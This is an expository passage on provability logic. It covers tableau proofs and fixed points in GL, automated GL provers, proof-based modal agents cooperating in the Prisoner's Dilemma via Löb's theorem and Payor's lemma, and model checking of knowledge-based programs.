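The test of Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, starts with a world where the axiom is false, so rule 2 puts □(□p → p) and ¬□p on that world's list. Rule 3 then opens a world whose list is ¬p, □p, □p → p and □(□p → p). Breaking up □p → p gives two branches. One adds ¬□p, which contradicts □p, and the other adds p, which contradicts ¬p. Both branches close, so the axiom is valid.

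For **reflection, □p → p**, the first world's list contains □p and ¬p. These don't contradict each other, neither can be broken up, and neither has the form ¬□B, so the procedure stops with an open list. The countermodel is a single world with no links, where p is false. Because the world has no links, □p is true there, so □p → p is false. By Solovay's theorem, PA therefore fails to prove some instance of reflection. We can identify such an instance with Löb's theorem, but not from GL's answer alone.

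**Gödel's second theorem**, ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, means that if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove its own consistency. The first world's list contains ¬□⊥ and, after a double negation is removed, □¬□⊥. Applying rule 3 to ¬□⊥ opens a world with ¬⊥, □⊥, ¬□⊥ and □¬□⊥. Since □⊥ and ¬□⊥ contradict each other, the list closes and the formula is valid. PA therefore proves this theorem about itself.

These examples needed only one new world, but □p ∨ □¬p, "PA proves p or refutes it", needs two. Its negation puts ¬□p and ¬□¬p on the first list, and each opens its own world. In one, p is false and □p is true; in the other, p is true and □¬p is true. Both lists stay open, so we get a countermodel with one world below and two end worlds above it. By Solovay's theorem, there is then a sentence φ for which PA doesn't prove □φ ∨ □¬φ. This gives a case of Gödel's first theorem, since PA can't prove φ or ¬φ: if it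 proved either one, then by D1 it would also prove □φ or □¬φ, and hence the disjunction.

The procedure always stops. Rule 2 breaks formulas into smaller ones, so the work at each world is finite. When rule 3 uses ¬□B, it puts □B on the new list, and every later application copies □B to the next list. If ¬□B appears again later in the chain, it contradicts □B and the list closes. Each boxed part of the original formula can therefore open at most one new world along any path. In many other logics with transitive links, a prover has to check for repeated worlds to avoid looping, but the extra □B makes this unnecessary here.

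We often want to know whether a claim C follows from a fact H that T can already prove about particular sentences. If T proves H, it also proves □H by D1, so we can test (H ∧ □H) → C. For example, the successor from the previous section carries out every act it can prove safe. For a given act, let d stand for "the successor does it" and s for "it is safe". T proves d ↔ □s, and we want to know whether the valve program can infer d → s from this. The test leaves an open list containing d, □s, ¬s and □(d ↔ □s), with no need for a further world, so the equivalence alone doesn't support the inference.

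### Solving self-referential definitions

The diagonal lemma produces sentences that refer to their own provability, but it doesn't tell us what they amount to. For propositional definitions, GL does. Suppose p occurs in a formula A(p) only under □, as it does in ¬□p or □(p → q). The fixed-point theorem, which de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, states that there is a formula B such that

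GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

B contains only letters from A(p), excluding p. It is also unique up to provable equivalence, meaning that if GL ⊢ C ↔ A(C), then GL ⊢ B ↔ C. So B, which doesn't refer to itself, can replace the self-referential definition.

Uniqueness holds because the value of a boxed formula at a world depends only on the worlds above it. Suppose two solutions agree at every world above w. Since p occurs only under □, A(p) has the same value at w for both, so they agree at w. No world is above an end world, so the solutions agree there, and by induction they agree at every other world. Without the restriction on p the theorem fails, because p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every formula solves p ↔ p.

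If p is the only letter, we can compute the solution rank by rank. Take p ↔ ¬□p, Gödel's sentence. At rank 0, □p is true because nothing is above, so p is false. Every world of higher rank has an end world above it, where p is false, so □p is false there and p is true. The formula ¬□⊥ is also false at rank 0 and true everywhere else, so it is the solution. The same method solves two other definitions. (⊤ stands for any tautology.)

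| Definition | p at rank 0 | p at rank 1 | p at higher ranks | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p ↔ ¬□p | False | True | True | ¬□⊥ |
| p ↔ □p | True | True | True | ⊤ |
| p ↔ □¬p | True | False | False | □⊥ |

The first row shows that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to Con. The same is true of every sentence that PA proves equivalent to its own unprovability, however it was constructed. The second row gives Löb's answer to Henkin's question. The sentence in the third row is equivalent to its own refutability, and therefore to the statement that PA is inconsistent. It is false, but PA can't refute it, since that would prove Con.

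Definitions with other letters can be solved by substitution. If the definition has the form p ↔ □C(p), where C(p) is any formula, the solution is □C(⊤), which we get by replacing p with ⊤. Let S be □C(⊤). If S is true at a world w, then by transitivity it is also true at every world above w. C(S) and C(⊤) therefore agree at those worlds, so □C(S) is true at w as well. If S is false at w, let v be a world of lowest rank above w where C(⊤) fails. C(⊤) holds at every world above v, so S is true at v and at all worlds above it. C(S) therefore fails at v too, and □C(S) is false at w. S and □C(S) are thus always equivalent, so S is a solution.

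In the third row C(p) is ¬p, and the method gives □¬⊤, which is □⊥. Definitions that don't begin with □ can sometimes be brought into this form. In Löb's proof, ψ was equivalent to □ψ → φ. If q stands for □ψ, then q ↔ □(q → φ), so q is equivalent to □(⊤ → φ), which simplifies to □φ. Substituting □φ for □ψ shows that ψ is equivalent to □φ → φ, the instance of reflection that the proof started from.

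The same method works for the relaxed condition from the previous section, ok(b) ↔ (safe(b) ∨ □ok(b)). If we write q for □ok(b), then q ↔ □(safe(b) ∨ q), so q is equivalent to □(safe(b) ∨ ⊤), which GL proves. So ok(b) is provable for every b, as we already showed using Löb's theorem.

A formula with several separate boxes requires repeated substitution. Reidhaar-Olson (1990) gives a particularly efficient algorithm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The theorem is useful for programs that act on proofs about themselves or each other, because their behaviour can often be written as definitions of this kind.

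### Provers and their cost

Goré and Kelly built a working prover from the tableau rules in 2007, using the Tableau Workbench toolkit. Their first version didn't always terminate, although the rules on paper do. Following common practice, they had rewritten every formula so that negations applied only to single letters. In this notation, "B is false at some world above" and the added entry "B is true at every world above" are no longer written as a formula and its negation, so the prover could fail to detect the clash that should have closed the list. It was then not guaranteed to expand the formula that would have exposed the contradiction.

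The second version left the added entry in its original form and checked for contradictions between whole formulas. Two later variants changed what the rule added. One of them ran slightly faster on some inputs but far slower on many others. Goré and Kelly compared running times on random formulas and proved that every version except the first is sound, complete and terminating. A proof that a decision procedure terminates covers the rules as stated, and a routine change of notation can invalidate it.

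Maggesi and Perini Brogi built their prover inside HOL Light, a proof assistant that accepts a theorem only if a small set of basic inference steps produces it. Their 2021 work had already verified in HOL Light that GL is complete for its finite models. A simple way to automate proofs is to translate a formula into a statement about models and pass it to HOL Light's general-purpose search. This method proved □(p ↔ q) → (□p ↔ □q), which had taken ten lines by hand, but failed on □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, one of the simplest instances of Löb's axiom.

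The newer prover labels each formula with the world where it is supposed to hold, and its rule for a false □A adds □A at the new world, as the tableau rule does. If the search succeeds, HOL Light produces a theorem stating that GL proves the formula. If the search fails, the prover prints the information needed to build a countermodel. HOL Light checks every step behind a theorem, but when the paper appeared it didn't check the countermodels. Maggesi and Perini Brogi planned to add that check. A user can also check a countermodel separately by evaluating the formula in the finite model.

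As a test, they ran the prover on 56 formulas that they had previously proved by hand in GL, and it took about 3.5 seconds in total, or roughly a sixteenth of a second each. It also proved, in a few seconds, several results about self-reference, including this one:

□(p ↔ ¬□p) ∧ ¬□□⊥ → ¬□p ∧ ¬□¬p

This states that PA neither proves nor refutes Gödel's sentence, provided that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. Given □(□p ∨ □¬p) → (□p ∨ □¬p), the prover correctly returned a countermodel. The three-world model described above also refutes this formula, because every boxed formula is true at its two end worlds. These results are encouraging for short formulas, but they don't show how well the prover handles hard ones. Maggesi and Perini Brogi call it a prototype that is "slightly naive" about efficiency, and they left tests on a standard benchmark set for later. *Growing a Modular Framework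 for Modal Systems* (2025) describes HOLMS, a library for several modal logics, which offers the same choice of outputs for GL.

Deciding GL is PSPACE-complete, meaning that a program can do it using memory bounded by a polynomial in the length of the formula, and that every other problem solvable within such a bound can be efficiently translated into it. But all known methods can take exponential time on some formulas, and most complexity theorists expect that no method avoids this.

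The HOL Light prover doesn't achieve the memory bound and can need exponential memory. Lyon and Taher (2026), in *Optimizing Proof-Search via Linearization for Gödel-Löb Logic with Tree-Hypersequents*, showed that provers of this general type can do better. Their algorithm keeps only one path of worlds in memory at a time. When a list contains several formulas of the form ¬□B, it tries the first, erases that work if the new world turns out to be possible, and moves on to the next. For a formula with N distinct subformulas, a path has at most N links, a record has at most 2N² + 3N entries, and total memory grows at most as N⁴. With 20 subformulas, a record has at most 860 entries. Checking all possible countermodels is far worse, since a formula of 20 symbols would require considering models with up to 2²⁰ worlds, over a million.

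Because it saves memory this way, the algorithm returns only yes or no. A countermodel can have exponentially many worlds, so a program that must write one down can't stay within the memory bound. Lyon and Taher prove that the erased pieces would always fit together into a countermodel, but their program doesn't assemble it. Someone who checks an agent's design and gets only a "no" therefore has to work out where the reasoning failed, whereas a countermodel would show which combination of facts has to be excluded. For formulas as short as those in this section, the designer can get both the answer and a countermodel using little time or memory.

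## Computing what programs do when they act on proofs about themselves

For some programs, a short formula about provability describes everything they do. A machine can then work out their behavior without running them, even when that behavior depends on proofs about itself. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) defines a class of such programs, called modal agents, and works out how they play the game against each other.

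In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In this version, the players are programs that meet only once, and each can read the other's source code before choosing.

A program could try to predict its opponent by running the opponent's code. If the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, without end, and neither ever chooses. Another program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the opponent's source code is identical to its own. It always gives an answer, and no opponent can take advantage of it, but it defects against a copy of itself that has one extra comment in the code. Modal agents avoid both problems by looking for proofs about what the opponent will do.

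### Four programs

Write X(Y) for "program X cooperates with program Y". If X(Y) is false, X defects.

- **CooperateBot (CB)** always cooperates: CB(X) ↔ ⊤.
- **DefectBot (DB)** always defects: DB(X) ↔ ⊥.
- **FairBot (FB)** cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it: FB(X) ↔ □X(FB).
- **PrudentBot (PB)** cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot: PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)).

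PA+1 is PA with an extra axiom, Con, which states that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves a sentence exactly when PA proves that Con implies the sentence, so PrudentBot's formula can be written with only one box operator, the one for provability in PA.

A program X is a modal agent if PA proves that its move against any opponent Z is equivalent to a fixed propositional formula about Z's moves, with every mention of those moves inside a box. The formula may use Z's move against X and Z's moves against some simpler modal agents. Requiring these agents to be simpler prevents circular definitions. For example, PrudentBot's formula may use Z's move against DefectBot because DefectBot's definition doesn't mention any other program. Programs can refer to themselves through the diagonal lemma.

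FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent will, and everything PA proves is true. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. PA can't prove that FairBot has this property, even when the opponent is DefectBot. In that case, "if FairBot cooperates, so does DefectBot" reduces to □⊥ → ⊥, which is Con, the statement that PA is consistent. Someone who trusts PA can still rely on FairBot, and FairBot can play without proving anything about its own safety.

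### FairBot against itself

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. Each cooperates if it has a proof that the other cooperates and defects otherwise, so mutual defection also looks possible, but Löb's theorem shows that both proofs exist.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". By their definitions, PA proves □B → A and □A → B. PA also proves that □(A ∧ B) implies both □A and □B, so it proves

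□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).

By Löb's theorem PA proves A ∧ B, and both programs cooperate.

The same theorem stopped the valve program from approving its copy. That program needed □safe(b) → safe(b), but a proof that a tank won't overflow has no effect on the tank. Here the sentence is about what two programs do when proofs exist, and the programs' rules make the implication true. Those rules are in the source code, so PA proves this instance of reflection without assuming that all its theorems are true.

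The argument doesn't require the two FairBots to share any code. They can even search for proofs in different theories, provided both contain PA. Barasz and colleagues point out that a FairBot using PA+1 cooperates with one using PA plus the false axiom □⊥, although these theories contradict each other. But the second FairBot is no longer safe. If its opponent cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, the false axiom lets FairBot prove that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates and the opponent defects.

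### Evaluating a match rank by rank

A match between two modal agents is a set of definitions in which every move depends on boxed formulas, so the rank method from the previous section applies. The definitions have no free letters, which makes the moves easier to compute. A world of rank n has worlds of every lower rank above it and no others, so the programs' moves at a world depend only on its rank.

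1. List every boxed formula in the definitions of the two programs and of any other programs they ask about.
2. At rank 0, mark every boxed formula true and compute each program's move from its definition.
3. At each later rank, mark □A true if both □A and A were true at the previous rank. Compute the moves again.
4. Stop when every boxed formula has the same value at two ranks in a row. The moves at that point are what the programs actually do.

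The table gives the results for four matches. Where it lists a single program, the opponent makes the same move at every rank.

| Match | Program | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | Both | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | Both | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
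| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | PrudentBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |

In the first match, each FairBot cooperates at rank 0 because every boxed formula is true there. At rank 1 each still cooperates, since the other cooperated at rank 0. Nothing has changed, so the procedure stops. Against DefectBot, FairBot's formula is □⊥, which is true only at rank 0.

When PrudentBot plays FairBot, the second half of PrudentBot's formula requires PA to prove ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB). Since FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, this reduces to the tautology ¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥. PrudentBot then needs only a proof that FairBot cooperates, so both cooperate by the same argument as for FairBot against itself. PrudentBot also cooperates with a copy of itself, because PB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥ as well.

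CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so in the last match the second half of PrudentBot's formula becomes □(¬□⊥ → ⊥), which is equivalent to □□⊥. This is true at ranks 0 and 1 and false from rank 2 upward. PrudentBot cooperates at the first two ranks, so a program that stopped as soon as the moves repeated would wrongly report that PrudentBot cooperates. But □⊥ changes from true at rank 0 to false at rank 1, so the procedure has to compare the boxed formulas as well as the moves.

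The computation always stops, because once a boxed formula becomes false, it stays false at every higher rank. If the match involves m different boxed formulas, their values can change at most m times. The values at each rank depend only on those at the previous rank, so once two consecutive ranks agree, all later ranks agree too. Every match is therefore settled by rank m.

A program's settled move is its actual move. Write □ᴺ⊥ for ⊥ with N boxes in front, which is true exactly at ranks below N. Suppose a program cooperates at every rank from N upward. Then "if □ᴺ⊥ is false, the program cooperates" holds at every world of every model in which the definitions hold throughout. GL therefore derives this statement from the definitions, and PA proves it. Since PA proves only true sentences, the statement is true and □ᴺ⊥ is false, so the program cooperates. The same argument works for defection.

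The rank at which a move settles also determines which theories can prove it. PA+2 is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. PA+N proves that a program makes a certain move exactly when the program makes it at every rank from N upward. PA proves that two FairBots cooperate, but proving that FairBot defects against DefectBot requires PA+1, and proving that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot requires PA+2.

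Doing this by hand easily leads to mistakes. Consider a contrary program that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. Against FairBot, it defects at ranks 0 and 1 and cooperates from rank 2 upward, so its move is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. Arbital's *Modal combat* works through this match and reaches an equivalent formula, but calls it false. The formula is true, because PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The contrary program therefore cooperates, and FairBot defects because PA doesn't prove that the contrary program will cooperate.

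Some matches take many ranks to settle. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each number K:

W(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(W)).

Against CooperateBot, WaitFairBot defects at every rank up to K and cooperates after that, so with K = 100 its move first changes at rank 101. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough.

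Computing a single match takes little computation. It needs at most m + 1 ranks and one pass through the definitions at each rank, although deciding GL is PSPACE-complete in general. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote a program that computes matches, and *A primer on provability logic* reports that it was efficient enough to verify the examples in their paper. The method also extends to other decision problems. *From halting oracles to modal logic* describes an agent with several possible actions by using one formula for each action and one for each possible outcome.

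### Why PrudentBot uses a stronger theory

PrudentBot exists because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, even though it could defect without penalty. Barasz and colleagues warn against thinking of every opponent as a person, which can make this cooperation seem decent. In their example, someone with a cold stays home to avoid infecting friends, even though the virus has "cooperated" by not mutating into something worse. The person owes the virus nothing, because it would have behaved the same way whatever they did.

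To avoid cooperating with programs like this, PrudentBot checks that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Suppose it searched for a proof of this in PA. FairBot does defect against DefectBot, but only because PA has no proof of ⊥. To prove that FairBot defects, PA would have to prove its own consistency, Con, which it can't do if it is consistent. The check would fail, and the altered PrudentBot would defect against FairBot.

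The rank method gives the same answer. The check becomes □¬□⊥, which is true only at rank 0, so the altered PrudentBot defects from rank 1 upward and FairBot defects from rank 2 upward. The altered PrudentBot also defects against a copy of itself, for the same reason. PA+1 has Con as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot and PrudentBot defect against DefectBot. According to Barasz and colleagues, using an even stronger theory in the second check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents and is just as safe.

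*Comparing Payor and Löb* argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile, because whether it happens can depend on the difference between PA and PA+1, even for someone confident that both theories are sound. As we saw, FairBot's core argument holds despite such differences. But PrudentBot's second check supports the claim of fragility, since a designer who used PA for that check would get a program that can't even cooperate with itself.

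A modal agent cannot do as well as PrudentBot without checking how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose X's choice depends only on how its opponent treats X, and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that X cooperates with it, so PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too. X's formula therefore receives equivalent inputs in both matches, so X must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

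A program called TrollBot cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against PrudentBot. More generally, if two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is another that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. This makes it hard to say what an optimal program would be, and a comment on Arbital's page concludes that modal agents probably have no deeply useful form of optimality. Some pairs of modal agents are still stable. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* notes that if one player submits FairBot and the other PrudentBot, neither can gain by switching programs alone, and they can't both gain by switching together.

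### Payor's lemma

Cooperation of this kind can also be proved without Löb's theorem. Andrew Critch presented such a proof in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, using a lemma by James Payor.

**Payor's lemma.** If T ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then T ⊢ x.

Let x be the statement "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* reads □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group proves it will cooperate, it does. The lemma's condition is then that the group cooperates if it can prove itself trustworthy. T proves each of these lines.

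1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by D1 and D2 from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, by assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by D1 from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses D1, D2 and ordinary propositional logic. It does without D3 and Löb's axiom, and it has no auxiliary self-referential sentence like the ψ in Löb's proof. (A program whose behaviour satisfies the assumption may still need the diagonal lemma to refer to itself.)

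Payor's lemma therefore holds even for boxes for which Löb's theorem fails. One example is a model with a single world that links to itself, which GL rules out. In this model □A is true exactly when A is, so □x → x is true even if x is false, and Löb's theorem fails. The lemma still holds because □(□x → x) is always true there, so the lemma's assumption makes x true.

*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* applies Payor's lemma to three agents, each with its own theory containing PA. Let E be "all three cooperate", and let □E mean that all three theories prove E. Each agent cooperates if its own theory proves □E → E. If all three theories prove this, all three agents cooperate, so the assumption of the lemma holds with E for x, and E follows. The argument is about six lines long, compared with about eighteen if one first proves Löb's theorem.

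No consistent theory of this kind can prove ¬□E, the statement that E has no proof, because it would then also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. This answers a reader's objection that an agent would also pass this test if it proved ¬□E. Such a proof would make □E → E vacuously true, which would be an odd reason to cooperate.

For programs that search for proofs in PA, the lemma shortens the proof but doesn't change the programs' behaviour. A version of FairBot modelled on it cooperates if PA proves "if I provably cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Let A be "this program cooperates" and B be "its opponent cooperates". Then A ↔ □(□A → B). Since A is equivalent to a boxed formula, D3 gives A → □A, and applying D3 again gives A → □□A. By D2, A therefore implies □B. Conversely, □B implies □(□A → B), which is equivalent to A. The program therefore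 cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, as FairBot does.

*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* argues that the new version is still easier to reason about, because ruling out defection takes models two worlds deep, compared with four for the original. A follow-up from July 2026 is titled *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot*. The lemma may matter more for agents that reason with probabilities. *Comparing Payor and Löb* treats it as a better starting point for them than Löb's theorem, though it doesn't give a decision procedure.

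### What the method assumes

FairBot defects when no proof exists, but a real program that searched through all proofs would run forever against DefectBot. Arbital therefore gives the programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a computation ever stops. A FairBot that could actually be built has to stop searching after a fixed number of steps, and *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) develops a version of Löb's theorem for such programs.

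The programs must also have each other's exact source code. If DefectBot could pass off CooperateBot's code as its own, FairBot would correctly prove that CooperateBot cooperates, then cooperate with DefectBot, which would defect. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange of code the most artificial part of their setup. They don't claim that intelligent agents in general will cooperate, and they say that applying the results to people, companies or governments would not be straightforward.

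Finally, a propositional formula about provability has to capture each program's behaviour, and many ordinary programs have no such formula. Suppose a program runs its opponent for one second and cooperates if the opponent cooperates within that time. It plays CooperateBot, and then a slow version that counts to a trillion before cooperating. PA proves that both opponents always cooperate, so every modal agent treats them alike. The program with the one-second limit cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so it can't be a modal agent. CliqueBot isn't one either, because it treats an exact copy of itself differently from a copy with an extra comment. In both cases the choice depends on a feature of the opponent's code (its speed or its exact text) that doesn't appear in any formula about the opponent's moves.

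## Model checking an agent that reasons about its own future

Provability logic describes a program only by what theories can prove about its moves. To study timing, memory or the order of events, engineers usually model the program and its surroundings as a finite set of states and check a claim about the system's runs. A run is the sequence of states, possibly infinite, that the system passes through. The most common claim is that no run enters a bad state.

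### Checking a tank by hand

Temporal logic adds operators for time to "and", "or" and "not". At a given point in a run, G p means that p is true from then on, F p means that p is true then or at some later point, and X p means that p is true at the next state. A system satisfies a formula if every run from its starting states does. Each link between states represents one step of time, and in most useful systems these links form loops, which the links in models of GL never do.

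Suppose a tank has levels 0 (empty), 1, 2 (full) and 3 (overflowing). If the inlet valve is open, the level rises by one each step. If the valve is closed, users draw off one unit or nothing. The valve program reads the level at every step, but its command takes effect only at the next step. It opens the valve if the level is 0 and closes it otherwise. There are eight combinations of level and valve position, and the tank starts empty with the valve closed.

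| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| 0, closed | 0, open |
| 0, open | 1, open |
| 1, open | 2, closed |
| 2, closed | 2, closed; or 1, closed |
| 1, closed | 1, closed; or 0, closed |

To check that the tank never overflows, we start with the first state, add every state it links to, and repeat this for each added state until no new states appear. This gives the five states in the table. None has level 3, so the claim is true.

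If the program instead keeps the valve open until it reads level 2, the same search finds a counterexample. The run goes from (0, closed) to (0, open), (1, open) and (2, open), and then the tank overflows. The program orders the valve to close when the tank is full, but one more unit flows in before the command takes effect.

The claim GF(level = 0), that the tank is empty again and again, requires a different search, for a reachable loop that never passes through level 0. The original rule allows such a loop at (2, closed), because users might never draw any water. The claim therefore fails unless the engineers add a fairness assumption, for example that users always eventually draw water.

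### Rules that depend on knowledge

The valve program's rule depends only on the current level. A more sophisticated agent might follow the rule "open the valve if you know that the tank will not overflow". *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) calls a program with such tests a knowledge-based program. It defines knowledge in terms of the agent's local state, which is all the information available to the agent at a given moment. The agent knows φ if φ is true at every point, in every possible run, where its local state is the same as it is now.

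A designer can write rules that depend on what an agent knows without specifying how the agent learns it. For example, a sender can follow the rule "keep sending the bit until you know that the receiver has it". If every message arrives immediately, the sender transmits only once. On an unreliable channel, it may have to keep sending until it receives an acknowledgement.

A computer can't run a knowledge-based program directly, because the agent's knowledge depends on which runs are possible, the possible runs depend on what the agent does, and what it does depends on its knowledge. Fagin and colleagues therefore treat the program as a specification. A standard program, whose tests use only the local state, implements the knowledge-based program if both prescribe the same acts throughout the standard program's runs. To check this, we compute those runs and evaluate the knowledge tests over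 them.

Some knowledge-based programs have several implementations, and others have none. Fagin and colleagues give two examples in which an agent has a bit that starts at 0. The agent can observe only the bit, and its only action is to set it to 1.

- **Self-fulfilling rule:** if you know that the bit will eventually be 1, set it to 1.
- **Self-defeating rule:** if you know that the bit will never be 1, set it to 1.

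The agent's local state stays the same until it sets the bit, so the test gives the same result in every round until then. The agent therefore sets the bit in the first round or never sets it.

| Behaviour | What the agent knows at the start | Self-fulfilling rule | Self-defeating rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the bit in the first round | The bit will be 1 | Prescribes setting it: consistent | Prescribes doing nothing: inconsistent |
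| Never sets the bit | The bit will never be 1 | Prescribes doing nothing: consistent | Prescribes setting it: inconsistent |

The self-fulfilling rule has two implementations, while the self-defeating rule has none. Giving the agent a clock doesn't help, because if it were going to set the bit in round 5, it would already know this in round 1, and the self-fulfilling rule would require it to set it then.

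Fagin and colleagues admit that these programs are contrived, but also describe a more natural case. A robot moves along a track from position 0 and should stop at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor reading may be off by one in either direction. The robot follows the rule "halt if you know that you are in the target region".

One implementation halts only when the sensor reads 3, since the robot must then be at 2, 3 or 4. It never stops in the wrong place, but with unlucky readings it can pass through the whole region without stopping. Another implementation halts when the sensor reads 3, 4 or 5. This is also safe, even though a reading of 5 could by itself mean that the robot is at position 6. At position 4 the sensor always reads 3, 4 or 5, so the robot never gets past position 4, and a reading of 5 tells it that it is there. The robot can know this only because it follows the policy that this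 knowledge justifies.

The robot's test is about its current position, so the problem doesn't require a rule that explicitly mentions the future. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (Knapp, Mühlberger and Reus, 2023) shows why simple iteration can fail to reach an answer. In its example, an agent can't observe a variable x, which starts at 0. If the agent knows x is never 1, it may set x to 3, and if it knows x is never 3, it may set x to 1. If we assume x stays at 0, the agent knows both facts, so x can become 1 or 3. But if x can become either value, the agent knows neither fact, so x stays at 0. The iteration alternates between these two results forever, although the program has two consistent interpretations, one where x can become 1 and one where it can become 3.

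Knapp and colleagues instead track the states that the program can definitely reach and those that it might reach. During the calculation, states can only join the definite set or leave the possible set, so the calculation always stops on a finite system. If the two sets end up equal, they give the program's behaviour. In the example they remain different, so the method leaves the outcome undecided.

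### Why proof-based rules have one outcome

Let A be the sentence "the agent sets the bit", and replace "you know" with "T proves" in both rules about the bit. The self-fulfilling rule becomes A ↔ □A, so T proves A by Löb's theorem and the agent sets the bit. The self-defeating rule becomes A ↔ □¬A. We saw when solving self-referential definitions that this makes A equivalent to □⊥, so the agent never sets the bit if T is consistent.

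The self-defeating rule now has a possible outcome because provability is weaker than knowledge in this model. In a system with only one run, an agent that never sets the bit knows that it never will. The proof-based agent also never sets the bit, but T can't prove this, because T would then prove its own consistency, so the agent doesn't find the proof that would require it to act.

For the self-fulfilling rule, the knowledge-based agent could consistently do nothing, but Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof-based agent finds a proof of A. The knowledge-based agent knows what holds in all runs that fit its local state, including the actual one, so each point in the model links to itself. Löb's theorem can fail in models with such links, as we saw with Payor's lemma.

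A rule with a single outcome can still be unsafe. If an agent's rule is to open a valve if T proves that it will open the valve, the agent opens it, even when the tank is full. With the knowledge-based rule, the designer can at least choose the implementation that leaves the valve closed.

As an earlier section explained, self-referring sentences make standard logics of knowledge inconsistent. Knowledge-based programs avoid this because their self-reference is in the program, not in a sentence of the logic. If a program's requirements contradict each other, the program has no implementation.

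### How hard it is to find an implementation

Testing a proposed implementation of a knowledge-based program is a model-checking problem. *Epistemic Model Checking for Knowledge-Based Program Implementation* (2010) applies this approach to anonymous broadcasting. Finding an implementation is harder, and is the subject of Vardi's *Implementing Knowledge-Based Programs* (1996). If an agent has one yes-or-no knowledge test and 20 possible observations, there are 2²⁰ ways to replace the test with one based on the current observation, which gives over a million candidate programs.

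Huang and van der Meyden (2016), in *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)*, report that even deciding whether an implementation exists is intractable, so we can't expect a method that is fast on every system. Their earlier *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) presents a tool that automatically finds implementations people previously had to derive by hand. The tool extends the model checker MCK and avoids the general problem by handling only cases where a unique implementation must exist. It requires that the agents always know the time and that their tests contain no temporal operators.

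Under these conditions, we can work out an agent's knowledge one step at a time. If the agent knows the time, whether it knows a fact about the present depends only on the states that the system could have reached by now, and earlier acts have already determined those. The track robot would therefore have a unique implementation if its local state included a clock. The tool still can't handle a rule such as "open the valve if you know that the tank will not overflow", because the rule's test is about the future.

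Another approach, which Huang and van der Meyden study in a 2016 paper, is to weaken the specification so that an agent may act only if it has the required knowledge, but doesn't have to act every time it has that knowledge. Such a specification always has an implementation, although it may be one in which the agent never acts. Under the self-defeating rule, for example, the agent may do nothing, because it no longer has to act on what it knows. Huang and van der Meyden look for more useful implementations by solving a series of model-checking problems on approximations of the final system, and they identify two approximations that are computable in polynomial time.

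### Can the model include the checker?

So far, someone outside the agent has run the checker. If the agent runs it itself, a complete model of the agent must include its states during the check.

Suppose the agent has a table with N entries that lists all its own states. Its checker spends at least one step on each entry. Without new input, a deterministic program that returns to an earlier state repeats the same steps forever, so a checker that eventually stops must go through at least N different states. Once the agent acts on the result, it enters at least one more state. The agent therefore has more than N states, so the table was incomplete.

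In practice the gap can be much larger. A checker that keeps a yes-or-no mark for each state of our eight-state tank has 2⁸ = 256 possible sets of marks. A complete model of the tank and the checker might need to distinguish all of them, as well as the checker's position in its search.

This doesn't prevent a program from containing its own complete text. As in the diagonal lemma, we can write a template with a gap and fill the gap with a copy of the template. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem shows that any program can obtain its own text in a similar way. The text describes the program's states without having to list them, so it can be short even when the number of states is enormous. A program of a few lines with 20 bits of memory can have over a million states.

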